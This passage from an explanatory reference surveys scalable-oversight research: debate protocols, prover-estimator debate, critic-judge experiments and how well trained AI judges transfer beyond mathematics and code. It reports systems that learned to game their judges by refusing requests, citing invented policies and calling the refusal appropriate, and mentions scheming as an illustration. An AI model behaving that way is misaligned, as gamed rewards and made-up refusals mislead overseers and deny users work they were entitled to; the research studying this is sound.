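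**Delayed questions.** Debaters can narrow their dispute to evidence that exists now, such as how many patients dropped out of an early trial, but not to the result itself. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin is never revealed. They also describe a way to settle disputes about long simulations by repeatedly halving the simulation, as with the primes, but it works only if each step has one possible result. Steps in a patient's life can have several possible results, so the judge still has to turn the evidence into a probability.

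**Contested forecasts.** A debate about AI and unemployment may end on whether AI is more like electricity or the mechanical loom. Informed people disagreed about this before the debate began, so the last step may be no easier to judge than the original question. The debaters could instead argue that nobody can know. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified. A tester can easily notice if debaters plead ignorance too often, but will find it much harder to tell when they should have and didn't.

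**Value questions.** Debaters can expose factual mistakes and inconsistencies, but the judge still has to decide whether the benefit is worth the pain. The formal results still apply if we define the judge's answer as correct, but then they guarantee only that the debate reaches the answer that follows from this judge's own standards. Irving and colleagues recognise that someone could accept debate as a way to settle whether a picture shows a cat but doubt that it would talk people out of a mistaken moral view.

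A judge can err even when the last step has a clear answer. People tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, which psychologists call *belief bias*. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, or choosing judges who resist the bias, but we need experiments to find out whether people judge well enough.

Zhang and colleagues drop the assumption of a perfect judge. In their model, a person questions a single AI system and accepts its claim once it passes enough checks. If each check catches a false claim at least 20% of the time, even allowing for the person's mistakes, a false claim passes 14 checks at most 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%, of the time. But each check can also reject a true claim by mistake. If a true claim passes each check 98% of the time, it passes all 14 about 75% of the time.

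Someone has to supply these error rates. For a conference timetable, a reviewer can do this by checking randomly chosen requirements against the records, but it is much harder for a forecast. The model leaves out statements with no definite truth value, so it may not cover value questions at all.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Narrowing a dispute also requires the honest debater to know where the other side went wrong. Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten subclaims is false. To find it, Bob, the honest debater, would have to factor the number, and no known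 method for ordinary computers can do that in a reasonable time. He can only guess which range to challenge, so he will usually lose even though both debaters know that Alice is wrong. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*, and it has come up in experiments as well as in theory.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed *prover-estimator debate* to deal with it. Each round has three steps:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims.
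2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.

The payoffs compare Bob's probability for each claim with the probability implied by his estimates for its parts. In the last round, they compare his estimate with a human judgement. Alice gains from Bob's errors only if she predicts their direction.

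In the factoring example, Bob can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Nine of the ten are true, so the one Alice picks is probably true, which means Bob is off by only 10 points and she gains little. Bob also has to give probabilities for combinations of subclaims. He can say that exactly one of the ten is false, which gives Alice's overall claim no chance of being true because it requires all ten. If he had treated the subclaims as independent, he would have given her overall claim a chance of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

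Keeping track of combinations takes a lot of computation. The upper bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so the method is practical only when Alice divides each claim into a few subclaims.

The protocol protects against false arguments better than it supports true ones. Bob can keep a dishonest Alice's average reward low with effort comparable to hers, even if she obfuscates. An honest Alice can be sure of her reward only if she can answer every subclaim she relies on and her argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if an error of at most ε in the probability of each subclaim produces an error of at most ρ × ε in the conclusion.

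If 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, the majority disappears when 2 of the 8 are wrong. Suppose that exactly 2 of the 8 are always wrong, with every pair equally likely. Each study then has only a 25% chance of being wrong, but the majority is certain to disappear, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 necessary steps is far more fragile. Each step could have a 1% chance of being wrong while the proof is certain to contain a mistake, so ρ is 100. The protocol rejects an unstable argument even if it is true. Stability also affects the amount of training, since developers need on the order of ρ^d debates of d rounds each to get a useful signal. With ρ at 4 and five rounds, that is about a thousand debates.

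A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem by redefining stability in terms of the separate probability of each subclaim.

Prover-estimator debate suits delayed questions and some contested forecasts better than ordinary debate does, because the evidence often consists of many studies, none of them decisive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest. But the estimator's probabilities cover what the debaters can't work out, and the protocol still treats the final human judgement as correct, so it doesn't help if informed judges would disagree about whether AI resembles electricity. The guarantees also hold only on average. Training rewards correct answers overall, but any single debate can still reach the wrong verdict.

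### Proxies and shared assumptions

Anyone who trains a judge on checkable questions for use on other questions relies on a proxy. Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the risk with the task of designing an experiment to reveal whether an AI system is honest. A developer might train on the easier task of predicting the results of existing honesty tests, because both tasks seem to require understanding how AI systems behave. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, a system could learn to predict their results perfectly and still design useless experiments. To rule this out, someone would have to evaluate the experiments it designs, which the proxy was meant to avoid.

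The same problem appears in the domain-adaptation bound as the unknown λ. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible solutions. Researchers could learn enough about generalisation to predict it without measuring it, though the bound is too weak to do this for a language model. Or they could get better at evaluating the true task, at least enough to test whether the proxy works.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying such methods on tasks that an expert can mark but a non-expert can't, and on research projects whose results appeared after the model's training data ends. The expert's marking resembles an expensive check on a costly question, and a finished project resembles a delayed question whose date has arrived. Neither gives us known answers to moral questions.

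The city council had to allow for correlated errors in only two forecasts, but the problem grows when a judge has to combine many pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new AI system is not *scheming* (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). Suppose we start with a 50% chance that the system is scheming, and each paper doubles the odds that it isn't. If the papers are independent, those odds rise to 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% chance of scheming.

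Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. After reading them, we still think there is a 20% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence and our estimate returns to 50%. The chance of scheming is then about 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50%, or roughly 10%. Treating the papers as independent understates this chance a hundredfold, even though no paper contains a mistake beyond its stated uncertainty.

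Shared assumptions can be hard to find. AI researchers built from the same model may share its blind spots, and so may the people who review their work. Checking the papers two at a time isn't enough, because every pair can be independent even when the whole set is not. For example, if you toss two fair coins, you can record three facts: whether the first is heads, whether the second is heads, and whether they match. Any two of these facts are independent, but together they determine the third.

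Even when the work is divided into smaller questions, someone still has to judge how relevant an experiment on one AI system is to another, and experts may disagree. The combined probabilities in prover-estimator debate can represent shared errors among a few subclaims, but a safety assessment may draw on dozens of papers whose common assumptions affect the whole argument.

On a costly question, a tester can discover such a mistake by obtaining the answer to the whole question as well as to its parts. On a contested forecast, fifty economists who learned from the same model may provide much less evidence than fifty economists with independent opinions, and the tester has no outcome with which to measure the difference.

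### When feedback produces expertise

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) brings together two schools of research, one known for exposing biases in intuition and the other for studying how professionals make good decisions in practice. It concludes that assessing an intuitive judgement requires knowing how predictable the environment is and whether the person had an opportunity to learn its regularities.

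Code and mathematics meet both conditions, since the same rules always apply and a judge in training can get feedback on millions of attempts. Program audits are about as regular, and money can buy some of the feedback. A doctor sees the fifteen-year results of only a few treatments in a career. An AI judge can study the records of thousands of old trials, so it has much more opportunity to learn, although those trials may not resemble future medicine.

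Forecasts about AI and unemployment may fail both conditions, because there are few precedents and little feedback. On value questions, the available feedback is usually someone's approval, which a judge could become expert at predicting without getting better at ethics.

### Which parts of judging could carry over

Judging involves several skills, and training on mathematics and code exercises some of them much more than others.

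*Checking steps* means seeing whether a conclusion follows from what came before. Mathematics trains this directly, and a contradiction is an error in any subject. Mathematics gives a judge much less practice at *noticing missing evidence*, because a mathematics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it. Training on such problems does little to teach a judge to check whether a drug company ran another trial and didn't publish it.

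Judging proofs gives almost no practice in *weighing sources* either, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. The value of a medical study depends partly on who ran it, how, and who funded it. *Calibration* is easy to train wherever answers are available. But when a judge is 80% sure of a proof, the doubt comes only from its own limitations, while an 80% forecast must also account for how unpredictable the world is. A judge could therefore be good at estimating how likely it is to be wrong about a proof and still be overconfident in its forecasts.

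*Choosing the standard* means deciding what would make an answer correct. Checkable questions never require this, because the answer key has already decided it.

The table rates how plausibly each skill would carry over from mathematics and code. The ratings are this reference's own analysis, not experimental findings.

| Skill | Costly | Delayed | Contested | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking steps | Strong | Strong for reasoning about present evidence | Strong, but seldom decisive | Strong for facts and consistency |
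| Noticing missing evidence | Partial; code review gives some practice | Weak without practice on real studies | Weak; people dispute what is relevant | Weak |
| Weighing sources | Partial; the judge can often test a claim instead | Weak, though past outcomes can teach it | Weak, with few outcomes to correct it | Weak, and only for the factual parts |
| Calibration | Partial; paid audits can test it | Uncertain; past outcomes can test it | Uncertain and hard to test | Applies only to the factual parts |
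| Choosing the standard | Rarely needed | Rarely needed, since people agree on the rule beforehand | Sometimes needed, as when people dispute the comparison | None |

A tester could check these ratings by planting different errors in otherwise sound arguments. If the ratings are right, a judge trained only on proofs should get better at catching a forecaster whose probabilities for three exclusive outcomes add up to 120%. The judge should improve much less at noticing that the forecaster left out the one recession that doesn't fit the argument.

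## Experiments that hide a known answer from the judge

To find out how well a judge handles costly questions, researchers can use ones that somebody has already answered. They withhold the answers, ask the judge for verdicts, and mark them against the answer key. Doing this before and after the judge trains on something else directly measures transfer to costly questions.

The design grew out of *sandwiching*, which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Non-experts try to match experts on questions beyond their own knowledge by using an AI system whose ability lies between that of the two groups. Kenton and colleagues simplified this by replacing the experts with an answer key and the non-experts with weaker language models. That made the experiment cheap enough to run on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each and about five million calls to language models.

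### Judges who lack the text and judges who lack the skill

In three of the nine tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, everyone saw the same material, and most judges were weaker models than the debaters.

When the article was hidden, debate made every judge except the weakest more accurate than it was alone. This is unsurprising, since the debaters could quote passages the judge couldn't see. Judges that read the article were more accurate still.

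Debate lost most of its benefit when nothing was hidden from the judge. On the five text-only tasks of this type, it helped one judge, GPT-3.5, and made no clear difference to another. It lowered the accuracy of the weakest judge and of the strongest, which was the same model as the debaters. These results are more relevant to questions that take a lot of work to check, since a judge who is shown all two million lines of a program may still not find the flaw.

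Debate beat consultancy on every type of task, but the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When Kenton and colleagues looked only at cases where the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen, the judges found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. Training the consultant on such verdicts could reinforce its mistakes.

### When a critic helps

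Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, returned to the case where nothing is hidden, using newer models. In their debates, a *proposer* answers the question and defends its answer, and a *critic* says whether it agrees and why. Neither has to defend a view it rejects. The judge then rules the answer correct or incorrect. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer without a critic.

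The experiment used 976 programming contest problems, where hidden tests decide whether a program is correct, and 120 puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. In each puzzle, the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. The answer has to match the hidden solution grid exactly.

They scored the judges by *macro-F1*, because accuracy can flatter a judge that approves everything. If 70 of 100 answers are correct, such a judge has an accuracy of 70% without catching a single error. F1 is calculated separately for each verdict:

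F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For the verdict "incorrect", P is the share of rejected answers that are wrong, and R is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "incorrect" and the F1 for "correct". The judge that approves everything gets F1 scores of 0 and 0.82, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge that approves 60 of the 70 correct answers and rejects 20 of the 30 wrong ones gets 0.67 and 0.86, for a macro-F1 of 0.76.

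The table gives the change in macro-F1, in points out of 100, when debate replaced consultancy. The last two columns give the share of reviewed transcripts with a correct verdict in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
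| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the top row was 7.3 points, and Elasky and colleagues consider this the more reliable figure for that pairing. The original prompt told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence, which lowered the judge's score in consultancy. The changes in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero, although the experiment could have missed a real gain of about three points.

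In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Judges that heard the critic scored within 3 points of the critic's macro-F1. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge. Those judges also checked less after hearing the critic, and tended to summarise its objection as if it were testimony.

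Debate mainly helped by making judges stricter about wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong answers the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct answers it rejected hardly changed. This is useful for training because approving a wrong answer teaches a system to repeat it, whereas rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement, and leaving out the later rounds changed at most 6% of verdicts in the successful pairings. The critic's independence mattered more than the amount of argument. On the coding problems, adding a second consultant with its own answer made no clear difference to one judge and made another worse.

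Elasky and colleagues also gave the transcripts from the first pairing to a judge as large as the critic. The larger judge's macro-F1 in consultancy was 0.81, compared with 0.69 for the smaller judge, but both scored about 0.83 in debate. Debate therefore improved the larger judge's score by only 3.3 points, compared with 14.0 for the smaller one. A critic seems to supply skill that the judge lacks, so a better judge gains less from debate.

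These findings rest on five pairings. A better critic and a judge that checks always occurred together, so the experiment can't show whether either is enough alone. The judges were also untrained, so the results don't measure transfer.

### Objections that a judge can't check

On a coding problem, the critic can name an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can trace the program with that input. On a grid puzzle, the critic can point to an example that breaks the proposed rule. In both cases, the judge can check the critic's claim without having to trust the critic. A program audit may allow the same kind of check if the critic can name the vulnerable line.

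The habit of checking may be of little use in judging the animal experiment. The judge can look up the dose if the critic objects that the researchers will use too little anaesthetic. But if the objection is that the benefit doesn't justify the pain, even a careful judge has to weigh it as an opinion, much as the gpt-oss judge did with objections it could have tested. The same is true of disputes about which earlier technology AI most resembles.

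Elasky and colleagues are more hopeful about other tasks that are hard to check. They suggest that a critic could point out a hidden causal assumption in a research proposal or a confounding factor in an experiment, and the judge could then look for it. They did not test this hypothesis.

They also advise developers to measure whether the critic outperforms the judge on the intended questions before relying on debate. An owner with a few finished audits can measure this.

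### New questions and newer models

In *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how far trained judges' skill carried within mathematics. For each of 40,000 Olympiad-style problems with known answers, they paired a correct solution with an incorrect one from the same model, so that a judge couldn't tell them apart by recognising a model's style. They trained three language models as judges, each by three methods, on about 70,000 pairs. A judge got credit only if it picked the correct solution with the two solutions shown in either order, so random guessing would score about 25%.

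They then tested each judge on new solutions to problems it had trained on, and on solutions to problems it had never seen. Some judges had trained on solutions from weaker models and others on solutions from stronger ones. In 17 of the 18 comparisons, the judge did 2 to 10 points worse on the unseen problems, and in the other it did 0.6 points better. The average drop was about 5 points.

Singh and colleagues conclude that judges don't fully generalise to new questions, but their figures show that much of the skill carries over. Before training, their largest judge scored about 38% on both the training problems and a set of new ones. After the most successful training, it scored 81% on the training problems and 71% on the new ones, so about three-quarters of the improvement carried over. Some of the rest may have come from remembering the answers.

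All nine judges trained on solutions from weaker models did worse on solutions from stronger ones, by 1 to 6 points. Part of this drop comes from the stronger models' solutions being harder to judge, since untrained judges also scored 3 to 5 points lower on them. The largest judge fell from 71% on weaker models' solutions to 65% on stronger models' solutions, but the same model trained on stronger models' solutions scored 71% on them. A developer may therefore have to validate a judge again when a new model arrives.

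### From easy questions to hard ones

Questions whose answers take a lot of resources to obtain are often harder than those whose answers take few, so it matters whether practice on easy questions helps with hard ones. Most of the evidence comes from systems that answer questions rather than from judges.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured the share of the possible improvement that easy training data could achieve:

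(E − U) / (H − U)

E, H and U are all scores on hard questions. E is the score after training on easy questions, H after training on hard ones, and U with no training. If a model scores 50% untrained, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, then training on easy questions has recovered 80% of the gap between U and H.

On school and college science, arithmetic word problems and general-knowledge trivia, easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the performance gap. They recovered less when they were much easier than the test questions. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples recovered 57%. The model needed only ten examples in its prompt, so Hase and colleagues suspect that the examples drew out knowledge it already had.

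When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions than training on hard questions did. This is a case for buying the cheaper labels, since expert labels in difficult fields can easily be wrong 20% of the time.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found much less transfer. They ranked questions by how well thousands of language models had answered them, divided each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, and trained models on one level at a time. The benefit was greatest at neighbouring levels and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. Sometimes the trained model did worse than before training.

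The two studies differ partly because they measure difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Kordi and colleagues found that these measures are poor guides to what is hard for language models, so questions that people call hard may include many that are easy for a model.

The two scores also measure different things. If hard training would add only 1 point, easy training that recovers 80% of the gap has added 0.8 points. Kordi and colleagues reported the change from the untrained model directly, which would show such a gain as 0.8 points.

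Judges may do better than these results suggest. Kordi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sun and colleagues in which reward models generalised from easy to hard questions, even though systems trained to answer the questions didn't always. But Kordi and colleagues think that study tested a narrow range of skills.

A change in a problem's form can matter more than a change in its difficulty. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training models on easy cases generally helped them with harder cases in the same form, such as five-step plans after training on three-step plans. But when the same procedure appeared in a different form, the training gave almost no benefit or even hurt. This is a concern for program audits, because a two-million-line program differs from a contest problem in form as well as difficulty.

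### From one subject to another

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, trained reward models as judges on one type of instruction and tested them on another, using 69 such pairs. A judge trained only on Python programming picked the better answer to American history questions 84% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. A judge trained on easy visual puzzles was right on 75% of much harder ones.

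They then tested what the judges had learned. One instruction, in simplified form, was to name an animal that barks and not to answer in capitals, even though the responder would receive $100 for using capitals. The judges often preferred answers that broke such instructions for a reward. They also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones.

The judges' choices could be predicted quite well by a crude rule: pick whichever answer was more predictable to the original language model, before any training as a judge. Averaged over all the pairs, the main judge agreed with this rule 70% of the time but was right only 66% of the time. It had apparently learned to favour responses that resemble ordinary internet text, which often coincides with following instructions. The crude rule also did well on many changes of subject, so the 84% on history overstates what the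 judge learned from programming.

Larger models did better at ordinary changes of subject, but on average they did no better on the tests designed to expose misunderstandings. Clymer and colleagues also tried seven ways of adapting the models. Even the best method was close to chance or below it on six of their 15 hardest pairs.

The models in that study are several generations old, and newer results on changes of subject are encouraging. *CodeScaler* (2026) describes a reward model trained only on code. On a standard test of reward models, it scored higher than an existing one, SkyworkRM-8B, in all three of these areas:

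| Area | SkyworkRM-8B | CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 73.6 | 76.9 |
| Mathematics | 75.0 | 79.9 |
| Chat | 80.6 | 83.0 |

The gain was larger in mathematics than in code. But a comparison with another reward model measures transfer only to the extent that the two models were equally good before the training on code.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a probe trained to tell whether answers to science questions met the criteria in a rubric. Without any medical labels, the probe reached a macro-F1 of 0.72 on medical rubrics, so some of what it had learned applied to medicine. A probe trained on medicine did better.

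Two further studies test only how well models answer questions. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), reinforcement learning on mathematics improved performance on puzzles but often made models worse at coding. *JudgeRLVR* (2026) describes training a model to judge solutions before training it to write them, but its science, coding and logic tests score the answers the model writes.

Researchers can also use hidden answers to test whether a judge is fit to train another model. In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026), a judge learned from example answers while a second model trained on its verdicts. On three tasks, the researchers had a program that could check answers, but they used it only to measure the second model's results. On one of these tasks, which combines arithmetic with code, the model trained by the largest judge eventually scored higher on the hidden check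 than models trained with the check as a reward, though it also trained for longer. The judge had learned from examples of the same task, so the result doesn't show that its skill would carry over to another subject.

### What an answer key can miss

Questions with known answers may not represent all questions that take a lot of effort to answer, because someone has managed to answer them. For example, programming contests have tests because their organisers chose problems that could be marked with tests. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to questions that almost no amount of human effort can reliably answer, such as unsolved scientific problems.

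Published answers create a different problem, because a model may have read them during its original training. Neither Hase and colleagues nor Kordi and colleagues could rule this out. A judge that has memorized the answer to a hard question will look skilled, but that memory won't help it judge a program that nobody has audited. Using test questions that are private, or that were written after the model's training data ends, avoids this problem.

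The answer key can also be wrong. Elasky and colleagues had a language model review all 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a popular set of programming problems, and it found faults in 57% of them. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including the first and last. From 1 to 10 January that makes ten days, but the test required nine. A critic can truthfully say that a sensible program will fail such a test. In earlier experiments with the uncorrected tasks, judges who had seen a debate approved 90% of the answers marked wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced much of this apparent failure of debate to mistakes in the tasks.

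Even a correct answer key checks only the judge's verdict, not the reasoning the judge accepted. In trial debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found a proposer that gave the right number but relied on a crucial step it hadn't proved. The critic accepted the step without checking it. Under the answer key, a judge that approved this answer would be correct, but a judge that accepts such reasoning may fail on the next problem.

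Clymer and colleagues point out that a good average may also not be enough for training. A judge that is right about 95% of ordinary answers could still reward a system that has found an answer among the other 5% and produces more like it.

None of these experiments tests a judge on questions where people disagree about what makes an answer correct. A researcher could hide an ethics committee's decision about the animal experiment in the same way, but if the judge's answer matched it, that would show only that the judge can predict what the committee decides.

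## Tests against human preference and expert opinion

When nobody knows the answer to a question, a tester can still compare a judge's verdicts with people's. For example, a company might ask annotators which of two chatbot replies they prefer and count how often the judge picks the same one. Much of the research on open-ended tasks uses this measure, called *preference agreement*, or a cheaper version in which a language model replaces the people.

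An agreement score is less informative than an accuracy score, though the two look alike. A judge that contradicts a proof checker has almost certainly made a mistake, but one that contradicts an annotator may have noticed something the annotator missed, and the agreement score still counts this as an error. Disagreement among annotators also limits how high the score can go. If 80% of annotators prefer the more popular reply in each pair, two annotators will agree 68% of the time, and a judge that always picks the more popular reply will match a single annotator only 80% of the time.

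There is little direct evidence on whether training a judge on checkable questions brings it closer to people's preferences. Whitehouse and colleagues' large judge improved much more on checkable pairs than on pairs that people had labelled, but it was trained on chat as well as mathematics. Most other studies measure the systems that a judge or a program has trained.

### Rewards from mathematics and from chat

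A system trained on mathematics with an automatic checker usually differs from one trained on chat with a reward model in both its training prompts and the source of its scores. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied these two factors separately in *Where and What to Reward?*, though they measured trained systems rather than judges.

Their main runs all started from the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, and used 5,000 prompts and the same training method. The prompts came from three pools:

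- competition mathematics problems with known answers;
- questions from the web with known answers, mostly in science and engineering but also in business, economics and history;
- open-ended chat requests with no reference answer.

A program graded the final answers to the mathematics problems, and a small language model compared the answers to the web questions with reference answers. The alternative, a reward model, scored the whole response without a reference answer, so the researchers could use it on all three pools.

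The table shows results from three of the tests, all as percentages. MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard measure how often a judge prefers the system's reply to one from a reference model, and AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for reply length. The judge was another language model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct.

| Training prompts | Source of reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
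|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Program | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web | Answer-checking model | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Half mathematics, half chat | Reward model | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The system trained only on chat scored 79.2% on MATH500, about the same as the 79.8% scored by the system trained on mathematics with an answer key. On AlpacaEval 2, the chat-trained system had a win rate of 61.2%, compared with 29.9% for the mathematics-trained system.

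Both the prompts and the reward contributed to this gap. Replacing the program with the reward model added 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 for mathematics prompts, while the same kind of change added 12.7 points for the web questions. Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward matters more when a prompt leaves room for responses to differ in more than the final answer. With the reward model held constant, switching from mathematics to chat prompts added another 26.9 points.

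Mathematics training did help with chat, raising the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 4.3% to 29.9%, about 45% of the gain from chat training. Some of this may have come from learning to give a finished answer, since the starting model had not been trained as an assistant. More checkable questions didn't seem to help further. An existing model trained on 46 times as many web questions reached only 30.3%. With chat prompts and the reward model, the win rate kept rising as prompts were added, from 34.8% with 1,000 to 46.4% with 3,000 and 61.2% with 5,000, although the larger sets also meant longer training.

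The order of training also mattered. When the researchers trained the chat-trained system further on mathematics with the program, its win rate fell from 61.2% to 52.2%.

The pattern held in a model twice the size, and on Arena-Hard it also held after a correction for length and formatting. A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, ranked the systems in the same order but gave much lower win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The chat-trained system won 21.9% of the time, and the one trained on mathematics with the program won 8.9%. The gap was 13 points with this judge and 31 with the first. We can be fairly confident that chat training worked better for chat, but we can't be confident about how much better.

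### What the systems reveal about judges

The 29.9% doesn't show whether skill in judging mathematics carries over to open-ended questions, because the experiment trained no judges. The program that marked the mathematics only compares a final answer with a key, so it can't judge a chat reply. A test of transfer would train one reward model on correct and incorrect mathematics solutions and another on people's preferences, then have both score the same chat replies. Yin and colleagues did compare three reward models, but all three were trained on the same preference data.

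The mathematics scores are more informative about judges. A reward model with no access to the answers improved a system's mathematics almost as much as an answer key did. Reasoning errors on MATH500 fell from 26.6% to 20.0% after chat training and to 19.6% after mathematics training, so the improvement was not just neater formatting. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong preference reward model may encode some aspects of correctness.

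Alternatively, the starting model may already have known how to solve many of the problems, and almost any sensible reward would have brought out that ability. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts raised its MATH500 score to 76.4%. If so, the reward model needn't be a good judge of mathematics, and its success would be weak evidence about problems beyond the starting model's knowledge.

The chat scores have their own weakness because a reward model trained the system, another language model marked it, and the two may give high scores to the same qualities for reasons that people don't share. The second judge reduces this concern, but it is also a language model.

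### When another model sets the standard

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* measures judges and the systems they train. The researchers needed far more labels than people could supply, so they used a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard to score each reply from 0 to 9. They then trained smaller models on about 164,000 examples to predict its scores.

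Some of these judges learned to give a score immediately. Others learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning and then practised with the reward

r = 1 − (ŝ − s)² / 81

where s is the gold-standard score and ŝ is the judge's score. A judge that is 3 points off receives 0.89, and one that is 9 points off receives 0. An invalid score costs it 1.

Training greatly improved the judges' agreement with the gold standard on replies they hadn't seen, and the reasoning judges lost most of their earlier lead over the others. This test didn't predict how the judges would perform as trainers. Systems trained by non-reasoning judges ended up scoring badly with the gold standard, while those trained by reasoning judges scored very well.

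Those high scores were misleading, however, because the systems had learned to write replies that deceive judges. They refused a request, cited an invented policy against it and called the refusal appropriate. Both the gold-standard judge and a different judge on a public benchmark rewarded this. A judge's good benchmark score therefore did not guarantee that it would train a system soundly, even when the standard for both was the same.

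People might not have been fooled by these replies. But the experiment shows that with any measure based on opinion, a system in training can raise its score by finding what the evaluator mistakenly approves of. The study also found that the gold-standard judge's written reasoning was essential for training good reasoning judges. Ordinary preference data usually records only which reply a person chose, so it may teach a judge less than these experiments suggest.

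### Adding checkable tasks

The developers of Kimi K2 tried to improve a judge of open-ended work by also giving it checkable work. According to the *Kimi K2* report, the model's critic first learned from public and in-house preference data. It then compared the model's responses in pairs, using written rubrics. Some rubrics set out the developers' core values, some were meant to stop the model from gaming the reward, and people wrote others for particular kinds of instruction.

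The critic learned from the model's latest attempts at tasks with verifiable rewards. Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on weaker models' solutions did worse on stronger models' solutions. Training the critic on the current model's attempts could reduce this problem, because the training data changes as the model improves.

The report claims that training the critic on verifiable tasks improves its verdicts on open-ended ones, but its account of the critic gives no figures and no comparison with a critic that skipped the verifiable tasks. The idea is plausible, but the main benchmark results are for the finished model, after every stage of training, so we can't tell from them how much, if anything, the verifiable tasks contributed to the critic's taste in writing.

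*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* describes a less successful attempt to combine the two types of reward, in an Indian-language model. The model's developers added the verifiable rewards to its training, whereas Kimi K2's developers used them to train the critic.

Their judge had scored 90.8% on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, compared with 87.3% for a judge nine times its size. Its lead was widest on hard pairs, in which the better-written reply has the worse content (86.4% to 77.4%). Training a system on this judge's verdicts raised the system's score by 13.2 points on one coding benchmark and by 8.8 points on a test of general knowledge. As in Yin and colleagues' experiment, rewards for open-ended quality improved performance on checkable tasks.

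But the same training lowered scores by 24 to 38 points when the task was to extract a short answer from a passage. The system usually still gave the right words, but it now put them in a full sentence, and the extra words lowered its score. Training with the judge had encouraged this habit in conversation, and it spread to tasks where users wanted only a name or a date.

The developers then tried again, with the judge scoring 70% of the prompts and programs scoring the other 30%. For each prompt, the system wrote 16 answers, and training compared them with one another. If a program marks all 16 right or all 16 wrong, the comparison teaches nothing, so the training software throws the group away. For a problem that the system solves with probability p, the chance of this is

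p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶

At p = 0.5 the chance is about 0.003%, but at p = 0.95 it is 44%. For about 40% of the problems in the pool, the system almost always succeeded or almost always failed. The software discarded between 35% and 49% of the program-scored groups and none of the judge-scored ones, so the real mixture was closer to 80:20. The developers stopped after thirty steps.

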